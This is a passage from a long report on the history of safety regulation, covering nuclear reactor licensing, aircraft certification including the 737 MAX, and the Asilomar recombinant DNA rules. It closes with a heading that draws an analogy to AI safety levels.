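The company therefore had the burden of proof at both stages, much like a drug company after 1938. But the AEC had few detailed standards for judging the evidence, because almost every early reactor had a different design. Fields expected to issue provisional permits for all the early power reactors. These permits let designers keep solving problems during construction, but they weakened the second check. By the time the AEC considered an operating licence, the company had spent most of the money, and a refusal would have been far more damaging than at the start.

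### The 1957 accident study and the liability cap

Insurers would not cover the full cost of a reactor accident, and manufacturers would not risk paying the rest. While considering a solution, Congress asked the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) how bad an accident could be. Brookhaven National Laboratory helped write the resulting report, WASH-740, which the AEC received in March 1957.

The study was based on a hypothetical reactor generating 100 to 200 megawatts of electricity about 30 miles from a major city. The reactor had a containment building, and the site boundary was only 2,000 feet away from it. Under the committee's old formula, a site that small would have suited a reactor producing about 1.4 megawatts of heat. The researchers assumed the reactor had run for 180 days, long enough to build up nearly its full stock of fission products, and considered three accidents.

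| What escaped from the containment building | Deaths | Injuries | Property damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None likely | None likely | Costs of evacuation and lost use of land |
| The most volatile fission products, such as iodine, and 1% of the strontium | 2 to 900 | 10 to 13,000 | Up to $205,000 |
| Half of all the fission products | 0 to 3,400 | 0 to 43,000 | $500,000 to about $7 billion |

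The ranges reflect different weather and sizes of radioactive particles. The researchers tended to choose pessimistic values when they were unsure, but warned that an extreme combination of conditions could cause even more damage.

The study called the chance of a major accident "exceedingly low" but had no good way to calculate it. Some experts refused to give a number. The others put the chance of a large release outside the containment between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor each year. The study noted that these figures had "no demonstrable basis in fact".

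It then used the most pessimistic figure for a rough comparison. With 100 reactors, a one in 100,000 chance per reactor per year means an average of one such accident every thousand years. If each killed 3,000 people, the average would be three deaths a year, or a yearly risk of about one in 50 million for each American. The yearly risk of dying in a car accident was about one in 5,000. The comparison is fair as an average, but it leaves out the difference between scattered car crashes and 3,000 deaths at once. It also depends on a probability that experts had essentially guessed.

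Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act that year. The government agreed to pay up to $500 million per accident beyond what private insurance covered, and the law capped total liability at the sum of the two. The most expensive accident in WASH-740 would have cost fourteen times the government's share. General Electric had told Congress that without such protection it would stop work on the Dresden plant in Illinois.

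Supporters argued that the law would help the industry and provide money for victims. Congressman Chet Holifield called it a subsidy and had asked whether government coverage would encourage companies to build closer to cities. Few colleagues seemed interested. The House had trouble keeping enough members present for the debate and passed the bill on a voice vote.

The Act strengthened the safety review by giving the safety committee, by then called the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a permanent place in law, making its reports public and requiring a hearing on every reactor. Holifield also wanted to bar the AEC from licensing a reactor when the committee objected, but the House overwhelmingly rejected this, so the AEC could still overrule the committee.

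### One agency with two jobs

The AEC had a strong reason to do so, because the 1954 Act required it to encourage nuclear power as well as regulate it. Commissioner Willard Libby worried that "this great benefit to mankind will be killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". For a time the office that licensed reactors also promoted civilian uses of atomic energy. Congress had considered creating two separate agencies in 1954 but decided against it, partly because they would have competed for the same scarce nuclear experts.

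The conflict became public in 1956 over a reactor planned at Lagoona Beach, Michigan. The safety committee said it did not have enough information to be sure the reactor would be safe there. The AEC issued a construction permit anyway, expecting further research to resolve the safety questions. The AEC's handling of the committee's report led Senator Clinton Anderson to demand the public reports and hearings in the 1957 Act. Some of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, without serious harm to the public.

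Congress eventually separated regulation from promotion through the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, which created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) (Walker and Wellock, 2024, *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2024*). The NRC took over regulation in 1975, while another agency took over research and promotion.

### What Three Mile Island showed

On 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators at Three Mile Island's second reactor stopped. The reactor shut down as it should. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure but failed to close again, and a light in the control room led the operators to think it was closed. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. Emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators misread their instruments, thought there was too much water in the system, and cut the flow. About half of the reactor's core melted.

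Safety analysts had concentrated on large, sudden failures, such as a break in the biggest cooling pipe. They tended to assume that equipment that could handle a large break could also handle a small one. The accident at Three Mile Island came from a few ordinary faults and a misunderstanding that lasted for hours. The equipment might well have prevented it if the operators had left it running. The NRC's *Generic Environmental Impact Statement for License Renewal of Nuclear Plants* now distinguishes design basis accidents from severe accidents, which involve multiple failures and are generally less likely but can do more harm.

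In September 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power and suffered no serious damage. An engineer at the company that had designed both reactors warned colleagues that the same mistake at full power could uncover the core, but the warning did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island. After 1979, regulators and companies put much more effort into training operators, improving control rooms and sharing reports of faults.

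The containment building held, and people nearby received very little radiation. This strongly supported having several layers of protection. But containment can fail, as it did at Fukushima in Japan in 2011, when a tsunami knocked out the power for cooling and three reactors melted down.

### The cost of review, and the orders of 2025

A company can now have the NRC certify a standard design before choosing a site. NuScale, an American developer of small reactors, began discussions with the agency in 2008. Marc's *NuScale Applies for first SMR license with U.S. NRC* reported that the application ran to 12,000 pages, and that NuScale expected the review to take more than three years and cost the company $45 million. The NRC received the application in January 2017, according to its *Application Review Schedule for the NuScale US600 Design*, and issued its final safety evaluation in August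 2020.

NuScale spent far more on preparing its application than the review was expected to cost. The company said the information for the application had taken over $500 million and more than two million hours of labour, or roughly a thousand people working for a year, according to Canary Media's *A small modular nuclear reactor just got US approval*. Some of that engineering would have been necessary under any rules. Even after certification, building a reactor required a separate licence for a particular site.

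In May 2025 President Trump signed several orders to speed up nuclear power. One of them, Executive Order 14300, required the NRC to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months and to rewrite its regulations. It also required the agency to reconsider its assumption that even a small dose of radiation carries some risk, and to reduce the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the minimum the law requires.

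According to the order, the NRC has guarded against remote risks without properly weighing the downsides of having less nuclear power. This criticism has some merit. The time and money spent on reviewing new designs have grown by more than new safety requirements can explain, and a small reactor has less electricity to sell to recover a large fixed cost.

Opponents fear that a deadline will push reviewers to approve a design before they understand it, and that White House pressure will weaken the NRC's independence. NuScale's later review suggests that the NRC can move faster without such an order. Power Magazine's *NuScale’s 77-MWe SMR Clears NRC Review, Sets Stage for First Firm Order* reports that the NRC approved a more powerful version of the reactor in less than two years and at a lower cost than expected. Nearly all of that review took place before May 2025, although the NRC's familiarity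 with the earlier design helped.

Another 2025 order directed the Department of Energy to approve some test reactors outside the NRC's licensing process. The department also promotes nuclear power, so one agency again handles both promotion and approval for those reactors, two jobs that Congress separated in 1974.

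## Aircraft: certification, and what happens when makers check themselves

In aviation, too, the U.S. Congress gave one department the jobs of promoting and regulating. The *Air Commerce Act of 1926* required the Secretary of Commerce to foster flying and to rate aircraft for airworthiness, or fitness to fly safely. Unlike the early reactor rules, the Act came long after people had begun dying in accidents. A writer quoted in The Saturday Evening Post's *A Pilot Reflects, Then Grounds Himself* counted 102 deaths in American and European aviation accidents since 1908, 64 of them in the first ten months of 1911. The Post Office began flying mail after the First World War, and only eight of the first forty pilots it hired were alive eight years later, according to Johnson (2011) in *Taking Off*.

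### Why the industry asked for rules

In the early 1920s, anyone with a few hundred dollars could buy an old government aeroplane and sell rides in it. TIME's *Aeronautics* reported a trade association's figures for 1922, when about 1,200 civilian aeroplanes were flying in the United States. Established companies ran half of them and had 12 accidents, while "gypsy" pilots, who flew from town to town, ran the other half and had 122. The association had an interest in blaming the gypsy pilots, and the figures don't include how many hours each group flew, but neither fact easily explains a tenfold difference.

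The established companies suffered from the barnstormers' reputation. Johnson writes that manufacturers hoped federal certificates would weed out unsafe designs and win the public's trust, while airlines feared a patchwork of state and local laws. Insurance was also scarce. Some insurers had paid out twice what they collected in premiums, and most insurers had left the market.

Before Congress regulated aviation, the industry's lobby was divided and often could not agree on what to ask for. Downs, in *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926*, therefore considers it not quite accurate that aviation was "the only industry that favors it be regulated by the government," as Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, claimed. Some politicians also objected that federal rules would take power from the states. Congress passed the Act only after it decided, in 1925, to hand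 the airmail routes to private companies, which would otherwise have carried the mail with no safety supervision.

### How a design gets its certificate

The Act let the Secretary demand full details of an aircraft's design and the calculations behind it. His department's first regulations used this power to create the type certificate, an approval of a design that covers every identical aircraft. According to *The First Federal Aircraft Type Certificate*, the Buhl company applied on 31 January 1927 for its Airster, a three-seat open biplane, and received certificate number one on 29 March. A manufacturer that chose not to apply had to put every aircraft it built through the same analysis and tests.

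The main steps have changed less than the amount of work in them.

| Step | In 1927 | For an American airliner today |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed basis | A government handbook set minimum engineering standards | The maker and the regulator agree which rules apply and how the maker will show that it meets each one |
| Analysis | The maker sent drawings and a signed stress analysis | The maker analyses the structure and works out how each system could fail |
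| Ground checks | An inspector compared the aircraft with its drawings at the factory | Engineers load the structure to one and a half times the greatest force expected in service, and test the engines, brakes and other systems |
| Flight tests | A company pilot flew first, then a federal inspector | Company pilots fly first, then the regulator's pilots or people acting for it |
| Certificate | It covered identical aircraft, and changes needed approval | The same, and each aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate |

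Aircraft certification is premarket approval, and the maker has the burden of proof, as a drug company does. But an aircraft maker has to satisfy a long list of written engineering rules, many of which regulators added after particular accidents. These rules make certification more predictable, provided they cover the design.

When existing rules do not cover a new or unusual feature of an aircraft design, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, writes an extra rule for that design, called a "special condition". The condition must provide the same level of safety as the existing rules, and the FAA normally publishes it for comment. Special conditions let the FAA handle a new technology without waiting years to rewrite its general rules.

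Boeing's 787 shows the limits of this approach. The existing rules did not properly cover its large lithium-ion batteries, so in 2007 the FAA wrote special conditions, including a requirement that the batteries not overheat uncontrollably. Boeing estimated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in ten million flight hours. In January 2013, when the fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours, two batteries overheated within ten days. The FAA grounded the American fleet for about three months. It had recognised the hazard and written a sensible rule for it, but had accepted a poor estimate of how the batteries could fail.

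### One in a billion

Engineers have to make such estimates because some failures are too rare to test for. Under FAA guidance, a catastrophic failure condition, usually one that would destroy the aircraft and kill people, should be expected no more than about once in a billion flight hours. A single aircraft flying nonstop would take more than 114,000 years to reach that total.

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from a rough calculation. Regulators started from a rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of these accidents, or one per ten million hours, to failures in the aircraft's systems. They then assumed that an airliner had about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the risk equally among them, which gave one in a billion per flight hour for each.

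Suppose airlines operate 5,000 aircraft of one type and fly each for 3,000 hours a year, or 15 million hours in total:

*15,000,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 = 0.015 expected events a year*

This means one event about every 67 years for each such condition. If the aircraft had 100 of them, each at the limit, the total would be 1.5 events a year. For a big fleet, the target is therefore less strict than it sounds, and it keeps passengers safe only if most systems do much better.

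Designers usually meet the target by adding backups. If a sensor fails once in 100,000 hours, the chance that two independent sensors both fail in the same hour is one in ten billion. That calculation is wrong if a single event, such as a bad repair or a collision with a flock of birds, can disable both. Whether a backup is needed also depends on how engineers classify the failure. A "major" failure makes the crew's work harder but leaves them able to cope. The FAA's guidance allows such a failure as often as once in 100,000 hours, so one sensor might be enough.

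### The 737 MAX

In 1926 Congress allowed the Secretary to accept reports from qualified people employed by manufacturers. Government inspectors were soon busy, since the total number of type certificates rose from 9 in June 1927 to 287 in January 1930, according to the FAA's *William P MacCracken Jr*. Today the FAA authorises large companies to check much of their own work. Boeing chooses and pays the employees who do this, but they act on the FAA's behalf when they find that a design meets its rules. The arrangement gives the FAA access to engineers it could not easily hire, but an employee who delays a project may upset the people who decide on promotions. AI developers also test their own models, but mostly without legal authority to act for a regulator.

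Boeing developed the 737 MAX under heavy pressure to compete with a new fuel-efficient Airbus. The size and position of the MAX's engines, which were larger and mounted differently than on earlier 737s, could make the nose rise too easily in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a small wing at the tail. In March 2017 the FAA approved the MAX by amending the certificate it had first issued for the 737 in 1967.

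MCAS became more powerful during development. Boeing first intended it for unusual high-speed manoeuvres. It acted only when it detected both a high angle between the wing and the oncoming air and strong acceleration, and it could move the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after test flights revealed a similar problem at low speed, engineers let it move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees and removed the need for strong acceleration. The software then relied on one of the two sensors that measured the angle of the air, and it could act again after a pilot had corrected it. Boeing had rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", assuming that pilots would quickly recognise and stop it.

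Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds to an unwanted activation of MCAS, the software that could automatically push the 737 MAX's nose down. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, reports that Boeing knew one of its own test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and had found the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not give the FAA this result and was not required to.

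In 2013, a Boeing employee acting for the FAA agreed with a plan to describe MCAS as part of an older system, which would avoid closer FAA review and extra pilot training. In 2016, one such employee raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor data and repeated MCAS activation, the two problems that later brought the aircraft down, but did not report them to the FAA.

Some of the FAA's flight-test staff knew that MCAS now worked at low speed, but the FAA group that set pilot training requirements did not. That group agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the group. Prosecutors later charged only one of the two, and a jury acquitted him.

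On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, told the crew to switch off power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain reported several warnings but did not record how the crew had regained control. The next day another crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019 another bad sensor reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people and bringing the total deaths to 346.

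A manufacturer has to expect that sensors will sometimes fail, and one faulty sensor should not have been able to put an airliner into a dive. Some commentators blamed the airlines, and bad maintenance may well have contributed to the first crash. Lion Air had a poor safety record, and its mechanic gave investigators photographs of the sensor repair that turned out to show a different aircraft. Pilot inexperience is a weak explanation, because the two Lion Air pilots had more than 9,000 hours on 737s between them.

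After the first crash, the FAA told airlines to remind pilots how to handle a stabiliser that moved on its own, but its order did not mention MCAS. In a December 2018 risk analysis, the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. It let the MAX keep flying while Boeing changed the software. The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019, after China, the European Union and Canada had acted, and allowed it back in November 2020. The episode cost Boeing billions of dollars, according to Levin's (2020) *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*.

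Boeing and the FAA maintained that the certification had followed the rules. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure took this as evidence that the rules were flawed. It called the FAA's weak supervision a case of regulatory capture, in which an agency serves the industry it is meant to control. A panel appointed by the Transportation Secretary had disagreed in January 2020, finding that delegation was effective and let the FAA concentrate on the most important work. The panel had a point, because a government engineer who accepted Boeing's assumption about pilots would probably have approved MCAS too. But an outsider who saw the simulator result would have had less reason than Boeing to overlook it.

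### Delegation after the crashes

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It kept delegation but made it harder to abuse:

- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that can move the flight controls without a command from the pilot.
- The FAA must check assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates findings on a critical design feature.
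- The FAA approves the individual employees who act for it, and companies face penalties if managers interfere with them.

The FAA had also taken back Boeing's authority to give individual aircraft their final sign-off before they left the factory, for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts that held it in place. Nobody died, and the fault was in the assembly rather than the certified design, but the FAA limited how many MAX aircraft Boeing could build each month.

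Boeing has since regained some of its authority. In 2025 the FAA renewed the company's general delegation for three years. From 29 September that year, it also let Boeing sign off some MAX and 787 aircraft again, with the agency and the company alternating weeks. The FAA said this would give its inspectors more time to watch production.

### Recorders and incident reports

Airlines and regulators also prepare for accidents before an aircraft enters service. The United States began requiring flight recorders on large, high-flying airliners in 1958. Early recorders scratched a few measurements, such as speed and altitude, onto metal foil. Modern ones store dozens more, and a second recorder captures the pilots' voices.

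Airlines must report accidents and certain serious incidents to government investigators immediately, and manufacturers must report specified failures to the FAA. The 1926 Act required the government to publish the causes of civil accidents, but officials kept their findings secret until newspapers pressed them to stop.

Compulsory reports can miss mistakes that end harmlessly. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after the crew misunderstood when they could descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. In 1976 NASA began running a confidential reporting system for the whole industry. People who report honest mistakes to it get some protection from punishment.

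Flying has become far safer since then. The MIT statistician Arnold Barnett and a colleague estimated that the worldwide risk of death fell from one per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–77 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–22, a period that includes both MAX crashes. It is hard to say how much of this came from recorders and reporting, because airlines also adopted better engines, flight simulators and devices that warn pilots of approaching ground. *Divided by Design* (Woolard, 2026), an undergraduate history thesis, gives more weight to institutional changes, especially the separation of accident investigation from regulation.

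The best evidence comes from individual accidents, where investigators can trace a fix to the recording that prompted it. Divers recovered the Lion Air data recorder three days after the crash, and its readings pointed to the sensor and the stabiliser. The FAA issued its order to airlines within a week of the recovery, four months before the Ethiopian crash.

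## Recombinant DNA: scientists halt their own experiments

Biologists agreed in 1974 to limit their recombinant DNA experiments before the technique had harmed anyone, whereas regulators wrote many aviation rules in response to crashes. Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers have joined from different sources, often different species. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* dates the first report of the technique to 1972. Researchers cut open a plasmid, a small loop of DNA that many bacteria carry, and insert a piece of DNA from another organism, such as a fly or a person. They then return the plasmid to a bacterium, which copies the foreign DNA every time it divides.

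### One cancelled experiment, then a letter

In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus called SV40 into *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), a common laboratory bacterium. SV40 seemed harmless in monkeys but caused tumours in mice and hamsters, as Time's *Shaping Life In the Lab* explained, and some strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut. In 1971 Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, phoned Berg to warn him that the altered bacteria might escape and infect people. After debating the hazards of genetic engineering with some eighty people at a summer school in Sicily that year, as *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes, Berg dropped the experiment.

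Berg's decision did not bind anyone else. New enzymes soon made DNA much easier to cut and join, and other researchers began asking for plasmids. Time's *Doomsday* reported that Berg was "really shocked" to find that some of them planned the same type of experiment he had given up. Scientists at a 1973 conference asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks, and the academy put Berg in charge of a committee.

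In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (July 1974), Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The second would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply by itself inside a cell, such as a plasmid. The group also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting. They acknowledged that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Two of them, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, had helped develop the technique for joining DNA to plasmids, so they were restricting their own work.

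In the DNA Learning Center interview *The moratorium letter regarding risky experiments, Paul Berg*, Berg later disputed the word "moratorium" because the committee had singled out certain types of experiment. The moratorium was still an agreed halt to those experiments. Many scientists protested, but all of them observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

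Nobody had the power to enforce the halt, and such appeals can easily fail. Aidinoff and Kaiser write in *We've Been Here Before* that in 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard urged his colleagues to stop publishing results on nuclear fission, and some refused. Berg's committee had an easier task because it asked for a short pause in a few kinds of experiment that few laboratories could yet do, and it promised a meeting within months to reconsider the pause.

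### The conference at Asilomar

The meeting took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar Conference Center on the California coast. The 150 people there included 52 foreign scientists, 16 members of the press and 4 lawyers, according to NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976). They had to decide whether to end the pause and how to make the work safe.

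*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reported that the participants wanted most experiments to go ahead with suitable safeguards. Their main rule was that the strength of the containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. They admitted that the first estimates would be "difficult and intuitive". Little was known about how long laboratory bacteria lived outside the lab, and even less about whether foreign DNA would help them survive. They therefore wanted strict precautions at first, with changes as the evidence improved.

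A few experiments seemed too dangerous for any existing laboratory. These included copying DNA from highly dangerous germs, copying toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make harmful substances.

For everything else, the participants proposed two kinds of barrier. Physical containment meant equipment and working habits that keep microbes inside the laboratory. Biological containment meant using bacteria too weak to live anywhere else, with plasmids that could not easily move into other bacteria. Berg and colleagues expected biological containment to contribute the most. A bacterium that cannot survive outside the laboratory will die there even if it escapes because a technician left a cabinet open.

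### Matching the laboratory to the experiment

The new NIH committee held its first meeting the day after the conference ended. NIH issued its guidelines on 23 June 1976, with four levels of physical containment that roughly followed the Asilomar proposal.

| Risk level at Asilomar | NIH level | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | P1 | Ordinary good practice in a hospital laboratory: lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
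| Low | P2 | Restricted access, and safety cabinets for work that could throw droplets into the air |
| Moderate | P3 | Air flows into the laboratory and not out of it, and staff wear gloves for infectious material |
| High | P4 | Air locks, showers on leaving, treated air and waste, and airtight cabinets that staff reach into through fixed gloves |

The guidelines also set three levels of biological containment for *E. coli* (Singer, 1977, *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*). EK1 meant the standard laboratory strain, K-12, which does not usually settle in a healthy gut. EK2 meant a strain or plasmid that scientists had weakened further and tested in the laboratory. An EK3 system also had to pass tests in animals, including humans or other primates.

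Every experiment needed both kinds of containment. The table below lists some requirements for "shotgun" experiments, in which researchers inserted a mixture of unidentified fragments from all of an organism's DNA.

| Source of the foreign DNA | Physical level | Biological level |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless bacteria that already swap genes with *E. coli* | P1 | EK1 |
| Plants that cause no disease and make no toxins | P2 | EK1 |
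| Cold-blooded animals with backbones, such as frogs | P2 | EK2 |
| Birds | P3 | EK2 |
| Humans and other primates | P4, or P3 with the stronger biological level | EK2, or EK3 with the weaker physical level |

Primate DNA required the most protection because it was the most likely to contain viruses or working genes that could harm people. Researchers could use less containment if they knew more about the DNA. For example, if a bird fragment was 99 percent pure and evidently free of harmful genes, they could lower either the physical or the biological containment by one level, to P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1. Each kind of containment was a backup for the other, like the layers of protection around a reactor.

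The final rules were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, according to NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*. The scientists at Asilomar would have let researchers do shotgun experiments with primate DNA in a moderate-risk laboratory if they used weakened bacteria. The NIH rules required either a P4 laboratory or an EK3 strain for the same experiments. There were very few P4 laboratories, and by January 1977 nobody had submitted an EK3 strain for approval. NIH also banned the deliberate release of any organism containing recombinant DNA into the environment.

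### A bacterium built to die outside the laboratory

Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, built the first *E. coli* strain that NIH certified as EK2. He named it χ1776 ("chi 1776") after the year of American independence. His patent on the strain and its relatives, *Modified microorganisms and method of preparing and using same*, describes several disappointments during the work.

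Curtiss began with bacteria that could not make diaminopimelic acid (DAP), which *E. coli* needs for its cell wall. They should have died without it, but they grew in some mixtures that contained none and also survived passing through a rat's gut. Curtiss found that a slimy substance the cells produced helped them live without DAP. He deleted the genes for it, which also made the bacteria very sensitive to ultraviolet light. The new version died without DAP but could still survive passing through a rat.

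Curtiss then made the bacteria depend on an outside supply of thymine or thymidine, which they need to make DNA. The resulting strain, χ1776, also had an altered outer membrane that left it vulnerable to bile, the digestive fluid in the gut. Finally, it could resist nalidixic acid, a drug that kills most wild bacteria, so researchers who suspected an escape could treat a sample with the drug and see whether anything still grew.

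A strain qualified as EK2 only if no more than one in 100 million copies of the plasmid's genes survived outside special laboratory conditions. If someone spilled a flask of 10 billion bacteria, at most about 100 copies should survive. The limit applied to the genes, not just the weakened bacteria, because the genes might survive by moving into a hardier microbe.

χ1776 could not colonise a mammal's gut even when no other microbes were competing with it, according to *Safety by design*. It was also tiresome to work with. Researchers had to add DAP to everything they grew it in and even to the liquids they used to dilute it, and its weak walls made the cells fragile. Laboratories eventually gave it up for strains that were easier to handle.

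### Cambridge makes its own rules

NIH enforced its guidelines mainly through its grants. A scientist had to estimate the hazard of each experiment, certify that the laboratory had the right facilities, and report accidents and serious illnesses among staff. In 1980 Martin Cline, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried without permission to treat two patients with recombinant DNA. NIH penalised him by restricting his existing grants and his chances of getting new ones for three years.

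That threat meant little to a company that took no NIH money. By the end of 1977 members of Congress had heard more than 100 witnesses and introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA. Several would have extended the rules to industry, but none of the 16 reached the full House or Senate. Many companies, including the drug maker Eli Lilly and the biotechnology company Genentech, submitted their work for review anyway, and from 1980 NIH had a formal procedure for this. Their cooperation made the gap less serious, but NIH could not have punished a company that refused.

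The public had little say at first. Nearly everyone who helped write the Asilomar proposals was a life scientist, although the experiments would take place in ordinary university buildings in cities. On the evening NIH released its guidelines, Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, opened a public hearing on the work planned at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He warned of "Frankensteins" in the laboratories. The city council called for a six-month halt to all P3 and P4 research while a citizens' board studied the question.

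Talbot lists the board's members: a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business, a community worker, a nurse, an engineer, a doctor, a social worker and a professor of urban policy. None had known anything about recombinant DNA. They heard more than 75 hours of testimony and in January 1977 recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions. The council agreed unanimously the next month. Aidinoff and Kaiser note that the extra rules included a city biohazards committee and regular inspections. These rules had the force of law.

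*Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, uses this history to argue that self-policing by technical experts is never enough to earn lasting public trust. Cambridge later became such a centre of biotechnology that people nicknamed it "Genetown". Harvard and MIT would probably have attracted companies anyway, but the ordinance clearly did not drive them away.

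The Cambridge board kept most of the scientists' rules. This suggests the experts had made reasonable technical choices, and the board's main contribution was to give residents a way to check the work and consent to it. NIH also moved toward broader oversight. From 1978 it required each university's safety committee to have at least two members from outside the institution, and NIH's own committee grew to 25 members, at least six of whom had to know about fields such as law, public attitudes or the environment.

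### Relaxing the rules

In December 1978 NIH lowered the required containment for most experiments and exempted some entirely. It then revised the guidelines about every three months, usually to loosen them further.

Part of the evidence came from specialists in infectious disease, who knew much more than molecular biologists about what makes a germ dangerous. Experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not turn it into a disease-causing germ. Curtiss himself came to think experiments with K-12 were harmless and called for less strict rules, according to the National Library of Medicine.

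Recombinant DNA research also gave people a reason to worry less. Biologists discovered that most animal genes contain stretches called introns, which a cell must cut out before it can make the right protein. Bacteria cannot cut them out, so a random piece of animal DNA is much less likely to produce a working protein in bacteria than people had feared.

The most direct test used polyoma, a virus that infects mice but apparently not people. NIH scientists put the virus's DNA into *E. coli* and gave the living bacteria to mice to see whether the mice would catch the virus. In 1979, the scientists reported that the mice had not become infected.

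The historian Susan Wright has accused the scientists who planned the risk tests of making them too easy. According to Grist, transcripts of a planning meeting show that they chose weakened bacteria rather than known germs partly for political reasons, and one scientist called the matter "molecular politics, not molecular biology". Wright also says that some test animals developed tumours, and that the results never appeared in a major journal. Weakened bacteria were a fair choice for testing whether the permitted experiments were safe, because researchers would use those bacteria. But the tests could not show what would happen if someone put the same DNA into a dangerous germ.

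In October 1982 the FDA approved the first medicine made with recombinant DNA, human insulin that Eli Lilly produced using altered *E. coli*. This was eight years after Berg's letter and less than four years after NIH first relaxed its rules. Lilly had to prove that the insulin was safe and effective, as the maker of any new drug must. Patients received only the purified protein, and the bacteria stayed in the factory. The first authorised outdoor test of altered bacteria, which scientists hoped would protect crops from frost, did not take place until 1987.

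### What the caution cost

By 1983, as Talbot wrote, thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant DNA clones, and nobody had demonstrated an actual hazard. Some scientists who had called for caution regretted it. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, signed the 1974 letter but later became one of the fiercest critics of the rules.

The bioethicist LeRoy Walters defends the early caution in his foreword to the memoir of Donald Fredrickson, who directed NIH at the time. He argues that scientists in 1975 had no firm basis for estimating the danger, and that the effort set research back by two or three years at most. He thinks the bigger mistake was issuing the 1976 guidelines without a clear procedure for revising them, so that people treated proposals to relax them almost as violations. Fredrickson estimated that recombinant DNA took up at least half of his time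 from 1976 to 1978. He also complained that the rules' restrictions made it harder to find out what the risks were.

The feared hazard may never have existed, so the lack of accidents does not show that the containment worked. The years after 1978 are more informative, because researchers did far more experiments with far weaker precautions and nobody got hurt. The strictest rules were almost certainly unnecessary for ordinary work with K-12. But nobody could have known this in 1974, and finding out was worth a delay of two or three years. The later part of the delay is harder to justify, because the evidence was already available and the rules were slow to change.

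Critics also objected that the organisers had left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda at Asilomar. Berg replied that safety was the urgent question in 1975, and that these other uses were still too remote to discuss usefully in a few days. His point is reasonable for human gene therapy, since the first authorised experiment was not until 1990. It is less convincing for weapons, because governments had run biological weapons programmes for decades and the Soviet Union was secretly expanding its own at the time.

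In February 2025 about 300 people met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 conference. This time the organisers invited social scientists, ethicists and security experts as well as biologists, and the agenda included biological weapons, artificial intelligence, synthetic cells and the release of altered organisms. The participants published a collection of separate appeals, which they called "entreaties", rather than a single set of rules. In 1975 a small group of specialists had agreed on one statement in a few days, partly because they had left out many of the questions that divide people.

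### From P4 to AI Safety Levels

Numbered containment levels long outlasted the strict rules of 1976. The P levels used equipment that laboratories had already developed for dangerous germs, and the US government's Center for Disease Control (CDC) already sorted germs into classes by hazard. In 1984 the CDC and NIH published a joint manual that set out four biosafety levels. They range from level 1, for microbes not known to make healthy adults ill, to level 4, for germs such as the Ebola virus, which are often fatal and may have no treatment.

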